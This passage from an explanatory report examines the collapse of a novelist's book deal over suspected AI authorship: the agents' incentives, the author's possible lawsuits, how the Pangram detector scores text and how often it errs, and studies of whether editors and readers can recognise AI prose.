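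But the agents would have received their $360,000 commission in stages. With an advance in four equal parts, the first payment would have been $90,000, and the others depended on the deal surviving until 2028. By 29 July that was already in doubt. According to Reporter.gr, Falade told The Wall Street Journal that a journalist had contacted him about rumours of AI use, and that he learned only hours later that Gerald was withdrawing his support. If the agents also knew that the story was about to come out, they were choosing between staying with a sale that might collapse anyway and leaving on their own terms.

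The agents' standing with publishers could easily be worth more than the commission. An agency that sells $5 million worth of books a year earns $750,000 at a 15% commission. If wary editors bought a tenth less from it for five years, it would lose $375,000, slightly more than it would have earned from Falade's deal. On those figures, the agents would do better to withdraw once they thought there was about a 50% chance that the book was tainted. If the damage to their reputation would cost them $1 million, they should withdraw once they thought that chance was about 26%.

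The agents also had a legal reason to leave. An agent who no longer believes an author's assurance but keeps repeating it to buyers may be liable for misleading them. So the agents may have found it too risky to stay even if they still thought Falade was probably innocent.

### What Falade could claim in court

Falade has hired lawyers, but no report mentions a lawsuit. He could bring several kinds of claim, most of them difficult to win.

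To sue Minotaur for breach of contract, Falade would first have to prove that they had a binding agreement. Reporter.gr writes that he signed a two-book contract. Antena 3's *Un scriitor de succes care semnase un contract*, a Romanian report citing the Italian newspaper La Repubblica, calls the contract "preliminary". The difference matters under New York law, which would probably govern a deal with a New York publisher. If the parties have agreed on every term and lack only the formal document, a court there can enforce the deal. If they have agreed only on the main terms, the court may require them to negotiate the rest in good faith, but those negotiations might not produce a contract.

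Falade would then have to show that Minotaur broke the agreement. Macmillan could answer that his own agent withdrew the book, and a publisher may normally rely on what an agent tells it on an author's behalf. Macmillan could also argue that the novel breached his warranties, and the court would again have to consider how he wrote it. If he won, he could seek the unpaid advance, less anything he earned by selling the book elsewhere. Part of that advance would still depend on his delivering an acceptable second novel.

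A claim against the agents would avoid some of these problems. Agents owe their clients loyalty and reasonable care. They may generally resign, but Falade could argue that they had no authority to withdraw his book from publishers, or that they acted carelessly by doing so within hours of a rumour. He would also have to prove that the withdrawal caused his loss. It would help if Minotaur confirmed his claim that it was still willing to hear his side. The agents would reply that they could not honestly keep vouching for the manuscript.

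To win a defamation claim, Falade would have to show that someone made a false statement of fact that damaged his reputation and was at least careless about the truth. If the court considered him a public figure, he would have to prove that the person knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. The withdrawal email would be hard to sue over because it mostly described what the agents could no longer confirm. Gerald's later statement that Falade gave conflicting answers is more specific, and a record of the conversations could prove it true or false. New York and Texas both allow one year to sue for defamation, so a claim over the email would expire around the end of July 2027.

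Falade suspects that a rival agent started a rumour to wreck the sale. If that is true, he could sue the agent for interfering with his business, but he would have to identify the agent and prove that they acted deliberately and improperly. An honest warning from an editor who disliked the prose would not be grounds to sue.

Falade has also said the accusations were racially motivated. A federal civil-rights law gives people of every race the same right to make and enforce contracts. To win under it, he would have to prove that he would have kept the deal if he were not Black. The Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that showing race played some part in the decision is not enough.

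In any of these lawsuits, both sides could demand unpublished records. The agents would probably have to hand over their notes and messages about what Falade told them, and he would have to hand over his drafts and devices. His research queries may be missing because the tool he used keeps little search history, according to Reporter.gr. He told the Journal that he used a model on his own device because his gruesome questions might have looked suspicious elsewhere.

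## How AI-text detectors work and what a score shows

The only public measurement of the novel's prose is Pangram's 97% result, reported by Publishers Lunch. How much it shows about the book depends on what the 97% refers to and how often Pangram labels human-written fiction as AI-generated.

### What the 97% refers to

Lewis, relaying Publishers Lunch, called the figure a "97 percent probability of AI use" but did not say who ran the test or how much of the book was tested. Schmidt says the newsletter ran it, and no one else is known to have identified the tester. The agents say they used no detector. *Por sospechas de uso de IA, se cae un contrato millonario*, a report in Argentina's La Nación, says they questioned Falade instead, for more than an hour by his account. This seems to conflict with reports that he denied anyone had asked him about AI.

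Some reports give software a bigger role in the deal's collapse. Antena 3, citing The Guardian, writes that detection software had "apparently" confirmed the editor's doubts, but does not name the program or who used it. Semafor's *Textual sleuths fight AI slop with Pangram* (2026) says Pangram has received credit for helping to end a lucrative book deal, but does not name the book. Neither claim fits Gerald's account, and the earliest known reports of the 97% figure date from 31 July, two days after the agents withdrew the novel.

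Pangram's *What does your AI detection score mean?* (2026) defines the percentage as the share of the document that contains AI-generated or AI-assisted writing, so "probability" is probably the wrong word for it. A 30% score on a ten-page paper means that about three pages show patterns typical of a language model. Pangram reports its confidence separately, as high, medium or low. The percentage from GPTZero, a rival detector, does express confidence, so "100% AI" means high confidence that AI wrote the whole document. A journalist used to one detector could easily misread the other's scores.

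A 97% share means that the detector flagged nearly all of the text. It does not directly indicate how likely it is that all those flags are mistaken, whereas a 97% probability would leave a 3% chance that the detector was wrong about the book.

The 97% share may also combine AI-generated and AI-assisted text. A sample result in Pangram's software documentation splits a document into 70% AI-generated, 20% AI-assisted and 10% human text. A newspaper could describe a novel as "97% AI" if it was 97% AI-generated, or if it was 40% AI-generated and 57% lightly assisted, though these would be very different books. The figure may even have come from an assistance score of 0.97, a separate number that Pangram gives each segment of a text.

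It is also unclear how much of the novel the test covered. Version 3.1 of Pangram accepted at most 75,000 characters at a time, or roughly 13,000 words. If that limit still applied in July, testing an 80,000-word novel would have taken six or seven runs. The 97% score is weak evidence that the test covered one long excerpt. If Pangram labels text in segments of about 400 words, flagging 32 out of 33 segments would produce 97%, and 33 segments make about 13,000 words. But segments vary in length, so a shorter sample or the whole book could also produce that score.

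### How Pangram learns to tell texts apart

Early detectors measured how predictable each word was. In an example from Pangram, a language model rates "walk" as far more likely than "harbinger" after "I'm going to take my dog for a". Pangram says the method failed because people write predictable sentences too. The Declaration of Independence appears so often in training data that language models can predict nearly every word of it, so some detectors labelled it AI-generated.

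Pangram is a classifier, a program that learns to sort texts into categories by training on examples whose categories are known. *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (Emi and Spero, 2024), written by Pangram's founders, describes the first version. They started with about 28 million documents from 2021 or earlier, when hardly anyone could have used a chatbot to write them. These included 7 million texts from books and 300,000 pieces of creative writing.

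Emi and Spero then had language models write a "mirror" of each human text they selected, on the same topic and of about the same length. For a two-star restaurant review, they asked for another two-star review of the same restaurant. For an essay, they had a model suggest a title and then write a new essay with that title. Without this pairing, a program might learn to associate restaurants with human texts and climate change with AI texts. When the paired texts match in topic and length, the program has to rely on differences in the writing.

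A neural network trained on these pairs soon stopped improving, at about 98% accuracy. That is too low for accusing people, because the network would mislabel one text in 50. So Emi and Spero ran it over their large stock of human documents and collected the ones it labelled as AI. They generated mirrors of those texts, added both to the training data, and trained the network again. They repeated this for as long as it helped. The false-positive rate (the share of human texts that the detector flags) fell from 0.85% to 0.01% on books held out of training, and from 1.51% to 0.02% on creative writing.

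To score a new document, Pangram divides it into segments and gives each one a label and a confidence level. It classifies each segment in the context of the longer document (Pangram, 2025). Since version 3.0, the labels have been human, lightly AI-assisted, moderately AI-assisted and AI-generated. Pangram then adds up the segments to calculate the share of the text under each label.

A detector's score doesn't give an author a reason they could answer. The blogger anotherpanacea, in *Stylometric Summer?*, considers Pangram the best commercial detector but calls it a black box. It relies on features that no reader could name, and another model adds the notes on flagged passages afterwards. An author could dispute an editor's complaint about a repetitive simile much more easily than Pangram's placement of the text on its internal map of styles.

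### Measuring how much AI changed a text

The first version of Pangram labeled a text as either human or AI, which suits a text written entirely by one or the other. But many writers ask a model to improve their own words. *EditLens* (Thai, Emi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways of mixing human and AI writing. If a person writes one paragraph and a model writes the next, the text can be divided into human and AI parts, but if a model paraphrases the person's paragraph, it can't, because every sentence contains something from both.

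For paraphrased text, Thai and colleagues estimate the amount of change instead. They collected human texts and had language models edit them, using 303 different instructions such as correcting mistakes or adding description. One of their measures of the difference between the original *x* and the edited version *y* is

change = 1 − similarity(*x*, *y*)

where the similarity comes from comparing numerical representations of the two texts. Identical texts have a change of 0. The researchers then trained a model to estimate this number from the edited version alone, because somebody checking a manuscript rarely has the untouched original.

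The resulting model sorted texts into human, AI-edited and AI-generated with 90.2% accuracy, compared with 73.0% for the older Pangram. Its scores also rose with heavier editing. Among the standard commands in the writing assistant Grammarly, "Fix any mistakes" produced the lowest scores and "Make it more detailed" some of the highest. But the fiction in its training data was short stories from a Reddit forum, not novels.

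Pangram has used this technique since version 3. In the version of May 2026, a segment counts as human up to a score of 0.25 and as AI-generated from 0.75, with the two grades of assistance in between. Pangram 4 followed by August. eesel AI's *Pangram 4 review* quotes its documentation, which gives the formula

score = P(AI-generated) + 0.5 × P(AI-assisted)

where each P is the weight, between 0 and 1, that the model gives to a category. A segment with weights of 0.6 for AI-generated and 0.4 for AI-assisted scores 0.8. The documentation also warns that the confidence level "is not a calibrated probability estimate", so "high" does not correspond to any fixed chance of being right.

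A single total also may not show how the editing was spread over the text. *MixDetect* (2026) treats the total as the share of the text that AI edited multiplied by the intensity of the editing. If AI completely rewrote a fifth of one novel and lightly retouched every page of another, both could have a total of 0.2. A publisher might well keep the retouched novel and reject the other.

### Tests on human and AI-generated fiction

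The most relevant independent test comes from the University of Chicago. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) gathered 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including 1,000 excerpts from novels published before 2000. Four language models wrote counterparts to each passage. Pangram flagged none of the human novel excerpts, which averaged 967 words, and missed none of the AI versions. GPTZero flagged 0.45% of the human excerpts, and an older open-source detector flagged 53%. Pangram did slightly worse on short texts, flagging up to 0.75% of human reviews and missing 2% of the restaurant reviews by one model.

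This is strong evidence that Pangram can separate human novels from unedited AI imitations, though a few features of the test favoured the detectors. For each genre, Jabarian and Imas chose the cut-off between human and AI text using the same passages they then used to measure errors. The human novels came from Project Gutenberg, a free online library of mostly old books. Emi and Spero took test material from the same library, so Pangram may have trained its detector on some of these novels. Even with no false positives in 1,000 excerpts, the true false-positive rate could be as high as about 0.3%.

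In *Scanning for Pangram errors*, the blogger veryfineprint, who runs a community for romance readers, tried to rule out the possibility that Pangram had simply memorised old books. The blogger bought 45 that had no digital edition, scanned them and ran the complete texts through the detector. Pangram divided the 2,883,616 words into 8,029 segments and flagged four. All four contained tables that the scanning software, itself an AI, had invented, in at least one case on a blank page. Pangram had therefore made no errors on the authors' own prose.

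The company's own figures are similar. *Pangram 3.3* (Masrour, Spero and colleagues, 2026) reports a false-positive rate of 0.01% on 10,495 long pieces of English creative writing, or about one text wrongly flagged, and says the detector missed 0.23% of AI-generated creative writing. Outside fiction, *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) found no false positives from Pangram or GPTZero among 200 human-written texts from before 2022.

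Detectors sometimes disagree. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compared Pangram with GPTZero on 1,000 newspaper articles. Of the 500 that Pangram labelled AI, GPTZero labelled 108 human. The programs disagreed on only ten of the 500 that Pangram labelled human. The comparison can't show which program was right about the 108, because nobody knew for certain who had written them. If a second detector labelled a manuscript human after Pangram had flagged it, that therefore wouldn't prove Pangram wrong.

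### Edited and disguised text

Results are much less consistent when AI has edited a person's writing. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested summaries of scientific papers from 2013 to 2015, before chatbots. Pangram flagged none of the originals but 64% of the versions that a language model had lightly edited. It flagged 80% of the lightly edited summaries from 2023 to 2025. So an author who wrote every sentence and then had a model polish them could easily get a high score.

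Detectors can also miss AI rewriting. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) reports that Pangram flagged only one of 5,000 human summaries but labelled from 26.5% (social sciences) to 45.2% (health sciences) of AI-rewritten ones fully human. The share it missed depended strongly on which version of a language model did the rewriting. A low score would therefore not have shown that Falade wrote without AI.

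One reason for these mixed results may be that AI editing leaves weaker traces than AI drafting. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) still found some habits in AI-edited text, such as using "notably" 27 times as often as people do. Counting partly assisted text as AI use also makes false accusations more likely. According to *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), Pangram rarely gave its "AI" label to essays submitted before ChatGPT existed, but its false-positive rate rose sharply when "mixed" labels counted too. This is another reason to find out which labels made up the 97%.

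People can also disguise AI text. *DAMAGE* (2025), a paper by Pangram's researchers, describes a detector trained against programs that do this. In June 2026 the publication Indicator looked for weaknesses in Pangram and then tested it on 2,154 samples. In a set of 588 that exploited a weakness, Pangram labelled 86% of the AI texts as human. The tester had chosen those samples to fool Pangram, so 86% is not its usual miss rate, and the tester was fairly impressed by its performance otherwise. The test also concerned AI text that passes as human, so it provides little support for the claim that Pangram wrongly flagged a novel written by a human.

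### Reported false positives and Pangram's replies

According to Niumata, Schmidt put her own newsletter through Pangram and got a score of 80% AI, although she wrote every word herself. Niumata calls this an 80% false-positive rate, but the 80% is the share of that one newsletter that Pangram flagged. Measuring a false-positive rate would require testing many texts by many people, and a detector with a rate of 0.01% could still get one newsletter almost completely wrong.

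If Schmidt's account is accurate, the detector made a serious error on professional prose, but outsiders have only her word for how she wrote the newsletter, just as they have only Falade's for the novel. Such errors are also more likely to become public than correct results. Substack, the newsletter platform, now lets readers scan posts with Pangram. If they scanned a million human-written posts, a detector with a false-positive rate of 0.01% would wrongly flag about 100, and the writers would have good reason to complain.

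In *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken, But I Would Say That It's Brittle*, the essayist Freddie deBoer writes that a reader accused him of using AI in an essay of about 5,000 words. Pangram rated a section of about 300 words as 100% AI and the complete essay, including that section, as 100% human, both with high confidence. When deBoer cut the section into smaller pieces, Pangram rated those as human too. DeBoer also added 71 words written by ChatGPT to 239 words from 2017. The combined passage should have scored 23% AI, but Pangram rated all of it as AI.

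The way Pangram divides texts partly explains this. A 310-word passage may well fit into one segment, and each segment gets only one label, so the result can jump straight from 0% to 100%. The company says the detector's resolution is about 75 words, slightly more than ChatGPT contributed. The contradictory results on the essay are more troubling because only the text around the disputed words changed. They suggest that anyone who tests a short excerpt of a novel should also test the rest.

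Pangram is not known to have replied to Schmidt's case or to deBoer's. In general, it says that longer texts give more precise results. DeBoer objects that a program that accepts 50 words ought to work on 50 words. Max Spero, one of Pangram's founders, told the Columbia Journalism Review that people distrust Pangram because earlier detectors were so bad (*Pangram Dreams of a Slop-Free Future*, 2026). The company does not claim that its detector is infallible. Masrour and colleagues acknowledge that false accusations can damage reputations and cause emotional harm. Emi and Spero strongly discouraged schools from relying on the program alone to decide whether misconduct occurred, and Pangram advises users to talk to the writer about how the text was drafted.

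### How often a flag is right

The probability that a flagged manuscript is AI-generated depends not only on the detector's false-positive rate but also on the base rate, which is the share of all the manuscripts checked that are AI-generated. A low false-positive rate is therefore not enough to determine that probability.

Suppose that agents test 10,000 manuscripts, of which 5%, or 500, are AI-generated, and that the detector catches 95% of those. It correctly flags 475. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it also flags 95 of the 9,500 human manuscripts. Of the 570 flags, 475 are right, or 83%, so about one accused author in six is innocent. At a false-positive rate of 0.01%, it flags only about one human manuscript, and 99.8% of its flags are right. In general,

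chance that a flag is right = *bc* ÷ (*bc* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

where *b* is the base rate, *c* is the share of AI-generated manuscripts that the detector catches, and *f* is the false-positive rate. The table keeps *c* at 95% and varies the other two.

| Base rate | Flag is right if *f* = 1% | Flag is right if *f* = 0.1% | Flag is right if *f* = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 49% | 91% | 99.0% |
| 5% | 83% | 98% | 99.8% |
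| 20% | 96% | 99.6% | 99.96% |

Even careful users misread false-positive rates. Pangram's rate of 1 in 10,000 is the share of human-written texts that it flags, but Veryfineprint explains it as the chance that a person wrote a flagged text. If 5% of the texts checked are AI-written, that chance is about 1 in 500, which is still small but 20 times larger.

If an editor already suspected Falade's novel, and editors' suspicions are right more often than chance, the appropriate base rate for AI use is higher than for an ordinary submission. But the editor and the detector may have reacted to the same features of the prose, in which case the detector's result adds less evidence than it seems to. The score would also be weaker evidence if someone had tested several excerpts, or used several detectors, and passed on only the highest score. As anotherpanacea points out, an error rate from a benchmark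 does not apply directly to a disputed case that people have singled out.

### Why a whole novel is a different problem

Pangram would divide a human-written novel of 80,000 words into 200 segments of 400 words. If it wrongly flags 1% of human segments and the errors are independent, it will flag about two. At 0.01%, it would flag one segment in every 50 such novels. To reach 97%, it would have to flag 194 of the 200, which has practically no chance of happening through independent errors. So if the 97% covers most of Falade's novel, such errors cannot explain it.

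But the errors might not be independent. All 200 segments come from one author, who may favour the same sentence rhythms and comparisons throughout. DeBoer argues that whatever features Pangram relies on, it will keep finding them in the work of anyone who naturally writes near the boundary between human and AI prose. If one novelist in 1,000 wrote this way and Pangram flagged nearly everything these novelists produced, its average false-positive rate would still be only about 0.1%. But an honest novelist in this group would score close to 100% on every book, so 194 flags would be little more informative than one.

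For a novel, the relevant error rate is the share of novelists whose style Pangram misreads, which the published tests measure less well than errors on segments. Veryfineprint found no misread authors, but its 8,029 segments came from only 45 books, so the true rate could still be as high as about 6%. In Pangram's test of 10,495 long creative texts, only about one was flagged. This is more reassuring, because the detector would probably have flagged at least one text by an author it consistently misread. But Masrour and colleagues do not give the number of authors or say how closely the texts resemble Falade's work. They also report no false positives on 91 essays by non-native English speakers, which is limited evidence about novels.

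Falade says AI detectors flagged his manuscripts from 2017, but he has not named the detectors. Anyone with enough of his older writing could use Pangram to test whether his lifelong style explains the 97% score. If Pangram flagged long passages of fiction that he had demonstrably finished before ChatGPT appeared, the score would lose most of its value as evidence against him. If it classified all of them as human-written, his style would become a much less likely explanation.

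### What even a correct score leaves open

Even if the 97% figure is right and covers the whole novel, it would not show who used the AI. Friends, freelance editors and agents may all work on a manuscript before it reaches a publisher, as Mia Ballard's friend did. Pangram analyses the finished wording, so it cannot show which of these people changed a sentence or whether the author knew.

The score also would not show what the AI was used for. Pangram lists using Grammarly, asking a chatbot to smooth a paragraph, and translating one's own text into English among the common causes of an AI-assisted result. A novelist who did any of these could still have invented every character and scene. The segment labels would help distinguish polishing from drafting, but not reliably, because Pangram treats edited text very differently from one test to another.

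Falade's admitted use of AI for research is unlikely to explain a high score, because a model's sentences do not appear in a book unless the author copies them. If the 97% score was correct, either his account was untrue or somebody else had put the text through a model.

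## Whether readers can recognise AI prose

On the night the deal collapsed, Falade asked why the world's top publishers would have joined the auction if AI had written his novel. Fourteen of them bid, and the reports mention only one editor who raised a doubt during the sale. The silence of the others is evidence in Falade's favour only to the extent that experienced editors can recognise AI prose.

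### What editors saw in the manuscript

According to La Nación, certain passages concerned the editor. Niumata describes an odd cadence, "over-symmetrical comparisons" and a flatness where a first novel ought to be rough but alive. She gives no source and doesn't claim to have read the manuscript, so her description is hearsay until somebody publishes the passages.

At least one editor who bid on the book read the entire manuscript without suspecting AI. The editor, quoted anonymously in Gillespie (2026), *In July, Publishing Deals Took a Walk on The Dark Side*, found the usual flaws of a debut: pacing problems, "clunky writing" and "maybe some try-hard metaphors". Colleagues in sales, marketing and publicity also read it and saw no sign of AI. But the editor was speaking after the scandal broke, when anyone who had bid had good reason to say that nothing had looked wrong.

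The two editors may have noticed the same thing. One reader could take an overly neat comparison as a sign of AI, and another as a sign of a beginner trying too hard. According to Reporter.gr, Falade told The Wall Street Journal that none of the editors he met during the sale asked him about AI, so any others who had doubts apparently did not raise them with him.

### Why publishers bid despite weak sentences

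Clumsy prose does not always put publishers off. Gillespie, who teaches novelists how to pitch their books, argues that publishers care more about the concept than the sentences, because an editor can fix clumsy writing but not a weak idea. Falade's premise was easy to sell. His hero leads a double life, like the chemistry teacher who makes drugs in "Breaking Bad", and Falade was a graduate student in his hero's subject. Interest from film companies probably raised the price further. One person in the trade gave Gillespie's readers a simpler explanation, that the editors "got blinded by the buzz".

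Minotaur planned to publish in 2028, so it also had plenty of time to revise the text. An editor who expects to rework a manuscript may read past an awkward paragraph that would stop a suspicious reader. Literary Hub's *It's getting harder to spot AI in contemporary publishing* argues that editors are better placed than anyone else in publishing to notice when a construction feels off, provided they have time to work closely with the text. Editors mostly do that work after buying the book. Reading an 80,000-word novel at 250 words a minute takes more than five hours, and a bidder in a fast auction may have only a few days.

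A bid shows that an editor thought the book would sell, but it is much weaker evidence that the editor had considered whether a person or an AI wrote it.

### An experiment in which readers did no better than chance

Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Text Classification Applied to the Detection of LLM-generated Creative Writing*, tested readers on crime fiction. They cut six detective novels by Agatha Christie and six by Dorothy L. Sayers into 8,068 excerpts of about 100 words. They then had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, rewrite each excerpt, keeping the key details but changing the structure.

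The researchers showed 119 people five pairs of excerpts, each pair an original and its AI rewrite. The readers had 90 seconds per pair to pick the AI version, without internet access. Of their 595 answers, 297 (49.9%) were right, about what guessing would produce. In an earlier experiment by two of the same researchers, 19 people judged ten excerpts and got 55% right.

This shows that most people cannot identify a few lines of rewritten Christie, but not that nobody can. Someone guessing on all five pairs has a 1 in 32 chance of a perfect score, so if everyone had guessed, about four of the 119 participants would have got one by luck. The test was therefore too short to tell a skilled reader from a lucky one. Few participants were native speakers of English, though all had a good command of it. With only five pairs, one or two misleading excerpts could also have lowered the average considerably.

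A simple program did far better on the same kind of text. It gives every word a weight, positive if the word is typical of the AI versions and negative if it is typical of the originals, and adds the weights up. *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (2026), which applies the same method to politics, writes the sum as

*s* = *α* + *w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + …

where *f* measures how much a given word appears in the text, *w* is its weight and *α* is a fixed starting value. If *s* is zero or more, the program labels the text as AI. Suppose "said" has a weight of −0.4 and "remarked" has a weight of +0.5. One such word hardly matters, but an excerpt contains about 100 words, and the small weights add up. The program labelled 98% of the test excerpts correctly.

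The weights also show which word choices distinguished the model's prose. Christie and Sayers mostly wrote "said", while GPT-4.1 tended to use "remarked", "responded" or "mentioned". It replaced plain adjectives such as "good" and "beautiful" with a wider range of synonyms, and its word choice was about 22% more varied overall. These differences are hard to see in a single excerpt because "remarked" is an ordinary word.

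But part of the program's success came from the age of the books. The word "exited" appears 61 times in the rewrites used for training but never in the originals, because English speakers rarely used "exit" as a verb before about 1960. GPT-4.1 also tended to turn British phrases into American ones. A new novel set in Houston would not contain those clues. The instruction to restructure each passage may also have encouraged the model to use synonyms, although Suvanto and colleagues found in preliminary trials that AI text remained easy to detect when they prompted the model differently.

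### An experiment in which readers were almost always right

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) found the opposite in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors*. They collected 150 nonfiction articles, mostly 500 to 1,000 words long, from American newspapers and magazines. For each one, they gave a language model the title, subtitle and approximate length and asked for a new article. Readers judged the 300 articles in five rounds of 60, marked the phrases that influenced them, and explained each decision in a paragraph.

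In the first round, four readers who didn't use chatbots for writing labelled 57% of the AI articles and about 52% of the human ones as AI-written, so they were close to guessing. Yet they rated their certainty at 4.03 out of 5 on average. A fifth reader, who edited AI-generated text every day, was almost always right.

The researchers then looked for more people like the fifth reader. They recruited ten editors and writers who often used language models and gave them five articles that most of the first group had misjudged. Five of the ten passed, and four of those went on to score at least 90% on the full set of 60. These four joined the original expert on the panel for the remaining rounds. By majority vote, the panel misjudged only one of the 300 articles, mistaking an AI article for a human one, and did about as well as Pangram.

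The paper's title therefore slightly overstates the finding. All five experts used chatbots for their work, but six of the ten frequent users who applied were not selected for the panel. One of the four poor readers also used chatbots daily, though not for writing. Experience with AI prose seems to help a great deal, but an editor who uses ChatGPT every day is not necessarily a reliable judge.

A panel is also much more reliable than one person. Over the five rounds, individual experts wrongly flagged between 1.3% and 12% of the human articles. One expert flagged nine of the 30 human articles in a single round. In the last round, after the researchers had told the model how to sound more human, another expert missed all 30 AI articles because they took slang and contractions as signs of a human writer.

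These differences matter a lot when only one editor complains. Suppose that 5% of submitted manuscripts are AI-generated and that the experts would do as well on manuscripts as they did on articles. The expert who made the most false accusations caught 88% of the AI articles, but would be right only about 28% of the time when flagging a manuscript. The expert who made the fewest caught 93% and would be right about 79% of the time. No one outside the sale knows which of the two Falade's editor resembles. The editor's confidence would not help answer that, because the readers who were guessing felt nearly as sure as the experts did.

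Unlike a detector, human readers can explain their judgements. The experts mentioned vocabulary in 53% of their explanations and sentence structure in 36%. They also noticed quotations that all sounded alike and failed attempts at wit, such as penguins that "stand on their own flippers". Several pointed out that people keep writing "says" where AI uses alternatives such as "notes" and "explains". The word-counting program found a very similar pattern in the detective stories.

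### What changes with fiction

Russell and colleagues tested fiction only in a pilot, using stories from a Reddit forum. The four non-experts caught 62.5% of the AI stories, slightly more than their rate for AI articles. But the Reddit authors typed in capitals, wrote "u" for "you" and swore, which made their stories easy to tell apart from a chatbot's tidy prose. Readers would not have these cues in a novel that an agent has prepared for auction.

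Studies of other creative writing have had mixed results. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), which examines accusations in Amazon reviews, cites an experiment in which readers identified poems correctly only 46.6% of the time and rated the AI poems higher for rhythm and beauty. In *Pron vs Prompt* (2024), literature experts judged 60 texts by the novelist Patricio Pron and the model GPT-4, and got better at recognising GPT-4's texts as they read more, apparently because its style was distinctive enough to learn. An editor who has read many AI submissions may learn in the same way. One literary agent told New Statesman (2026) about growing "repetition and inauthenticity" in submissions, although that agent handles mostly nonfiction and could not know how many AI texts had gone unnoticed.

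Some differences between human and AI prose only show in longer texts. *StoryScope* (2026) cites research that found more cultural nuance, emotional ambiguity and unexpected twists in human stories than in GPT-generated ones. A reader needs far more than six lines to judge a twist. Repetition also takes time to notice. It was the main complaint of the Reddit user who questioned "Shy Girl", according to the University of Liverpool's *A popular horror novel was pulled over AI concerns* (2026).

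*StoryScope* notes that AI edits to part of a human text are harder to detect than text that AI wrote entirely. If a model had polished a few chapters of a novel, thirteen careful editors could easily miss it. Low expectations of AI can also mislead readers. An editor of the literary magazine EPOCH admits to having once failed to suspect a piece of writing because AI did not seem capable of it. Developers have since replaced the models in most of these experiments with better ones, so the success rates may no longer hold for either readers or detection programs.

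### Eighteen contrasts and 46 dashes

The only specific figures about Falade's style come from a detection software report. Falade says a journalist obtained it by running the manuscript through the software without his consent. The report counted 18 "not X, but Y" constructions and 46 em dashes, according to SmarterArticles. SmarterArticles does not give the number of words examined, so readers cannot tell whether the counts cover the whole manuscript.

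The counts are almost meaningless without the length of the sample. The table shows how often each feature would occur per 1,000 words in samples of different sizes.

| Text examined | Em dashes per 1,000 words | "Not X, but Y" per 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 words, about one chapter | 15.3 | 6.0 |
| 13,000 words, a long excerpt | 3.5 | 1.4 |
| 80,000 words, a whole novel | 0.6 | 0.2 |

A "not X, but Y" construction would appear every 167 words in a single chapter, which most readers would find irritating, but only once in about 4,400 words in a whole novel, where few would notice it. Similarly, a 3,385-word short story with 28 dashes has 8.3 per 1,000 words, about fourteen times the rate of an 80,000-word novel with 46.

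Even a reliable dash rate needs a baseline. Crime novels contain a lot of dialogue, and novelists use dashes to mark speech that breaks off or is interrupted. A 114-word Sayers excerpt that Suvanto and colleagues print contains two dashes, or about 18 per 1,000 words, and GPT-4.1's version also has two. The excerpt is too short to establish Sayers's usual rate, but it shows that a high rate alone is weak evidence of AI use. A fair comparison would use whole crime novels from before 2022 with a similar amount of dialogue. The report on Falade's manuscript is not known to have included such a comparison.

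The best comparison is the author's own earlier work. Miranda (2026) makes this point from experience in *The Em Dash Is Only an AI Fingerprint If You Didn't Already*. Miranda started using em dashes because of a writing guide, long before ChatGPT, and has recently had to put up with remarks about them. If Falade's 2017 manuscripts contain dashes and contrasts at the same rate, the counts are no evidence of AI. A large increase in both after 2022 would deserve an explanation, though writers can also change their habits or pick up new ones from what they read.

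Dashes are a poor clue. The experts in the study by Russell and colleagues treated them as a sign of human writing, because the models of the time tended not to use them. Less than two years later, people cite them as a sign of AI. The word-counting program's accuracy barely changed when the researchers removed all punctuation from the detective stories. The "not X, but Y" contrast is a somewhat better clue, since the experts associated "it's not just this, it's this" with AI. But people used such contrasts for centuries before chatbots, and the linguist Gorrie argues in *Leave the em-dash alone* that neither feature is what makes AI prose bad.

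### An editor with a whole novel

An editor who reads a complete manuscript is in a different position from the readers in either experiment.

| | Suvanto and colleagues | Russell and colleagues | An editor at an auction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Two short excerpts of crime fiction | An article, usually under 1,000 words | A whole novel |
| Time | 90 seconds a pair | About 5 to 8 minutes an article | Several hours |
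| Readers | 119 people, few of them native speakers | Five experts chosen for accuracy | A professional whose experience with AI is unknown |
| Task | Find the AI text | Find the AI texts | Decide whether to buy the book |
| Share of AI texts | Half | Half | Unknown |

An editor reading a whole book has more evidence than someone reading a short excerpt. Suppose a habit appears once per 1,000 words in AI prose and once per 4,000 in most human prose. A 100-word excerpt would usually contain no example of it, whoever wrote it. An 80,000-word novel would contain about 80 examples if AI wrote it and about 20 if a typical person did. Readers' chance-level results on short excerpts are therefore a poor guide to what an editor can notice in a book. But the extra length does not help an editor, or a detector, distinguish AI prose from the work of a human author who happens to share the habit.

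An editor at an auction is at a disadvantage compared with the readers in both experiments, who were asked only to look for AI text. The editor is thinking about plot, sales and the other bidders, and may never consider whether the author used AI. None of these studies tested how often working editors notice AI in a full-length novel under those conditions.

That missing number decides what the silence of Falade's other bidders is worth. Suppose that AI wrote none of the novel, and that each of the fourteen editors independently had a 5% chance of wrongly suspecting it and speaking up. The chance that exactly one would do so is

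14 × 0.05 × 0.95¹³ ≈ 36%

Now suppose that AI wrote the novel, but that editors caught up in an auction had only a 10% chance of noticing and speaking up. The chance of exactly one complaint is

14 × 0.10 × 0.90¹³ ≈ 36%

On these assumptions, a single complaint is equally likely under either explanation. If editors caught AI prose nine times out of ten, as the experts did, thirteen of them would almost never all miss it, and Falade's argument would be very strong. The argument also depends on editors reporting what they noticed. Sneider heard that several people in the trade had suspected AI early on, and an editor who wants to win an auction has little reason to mention that suspicion.

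## How an author's account of the writing can be checked

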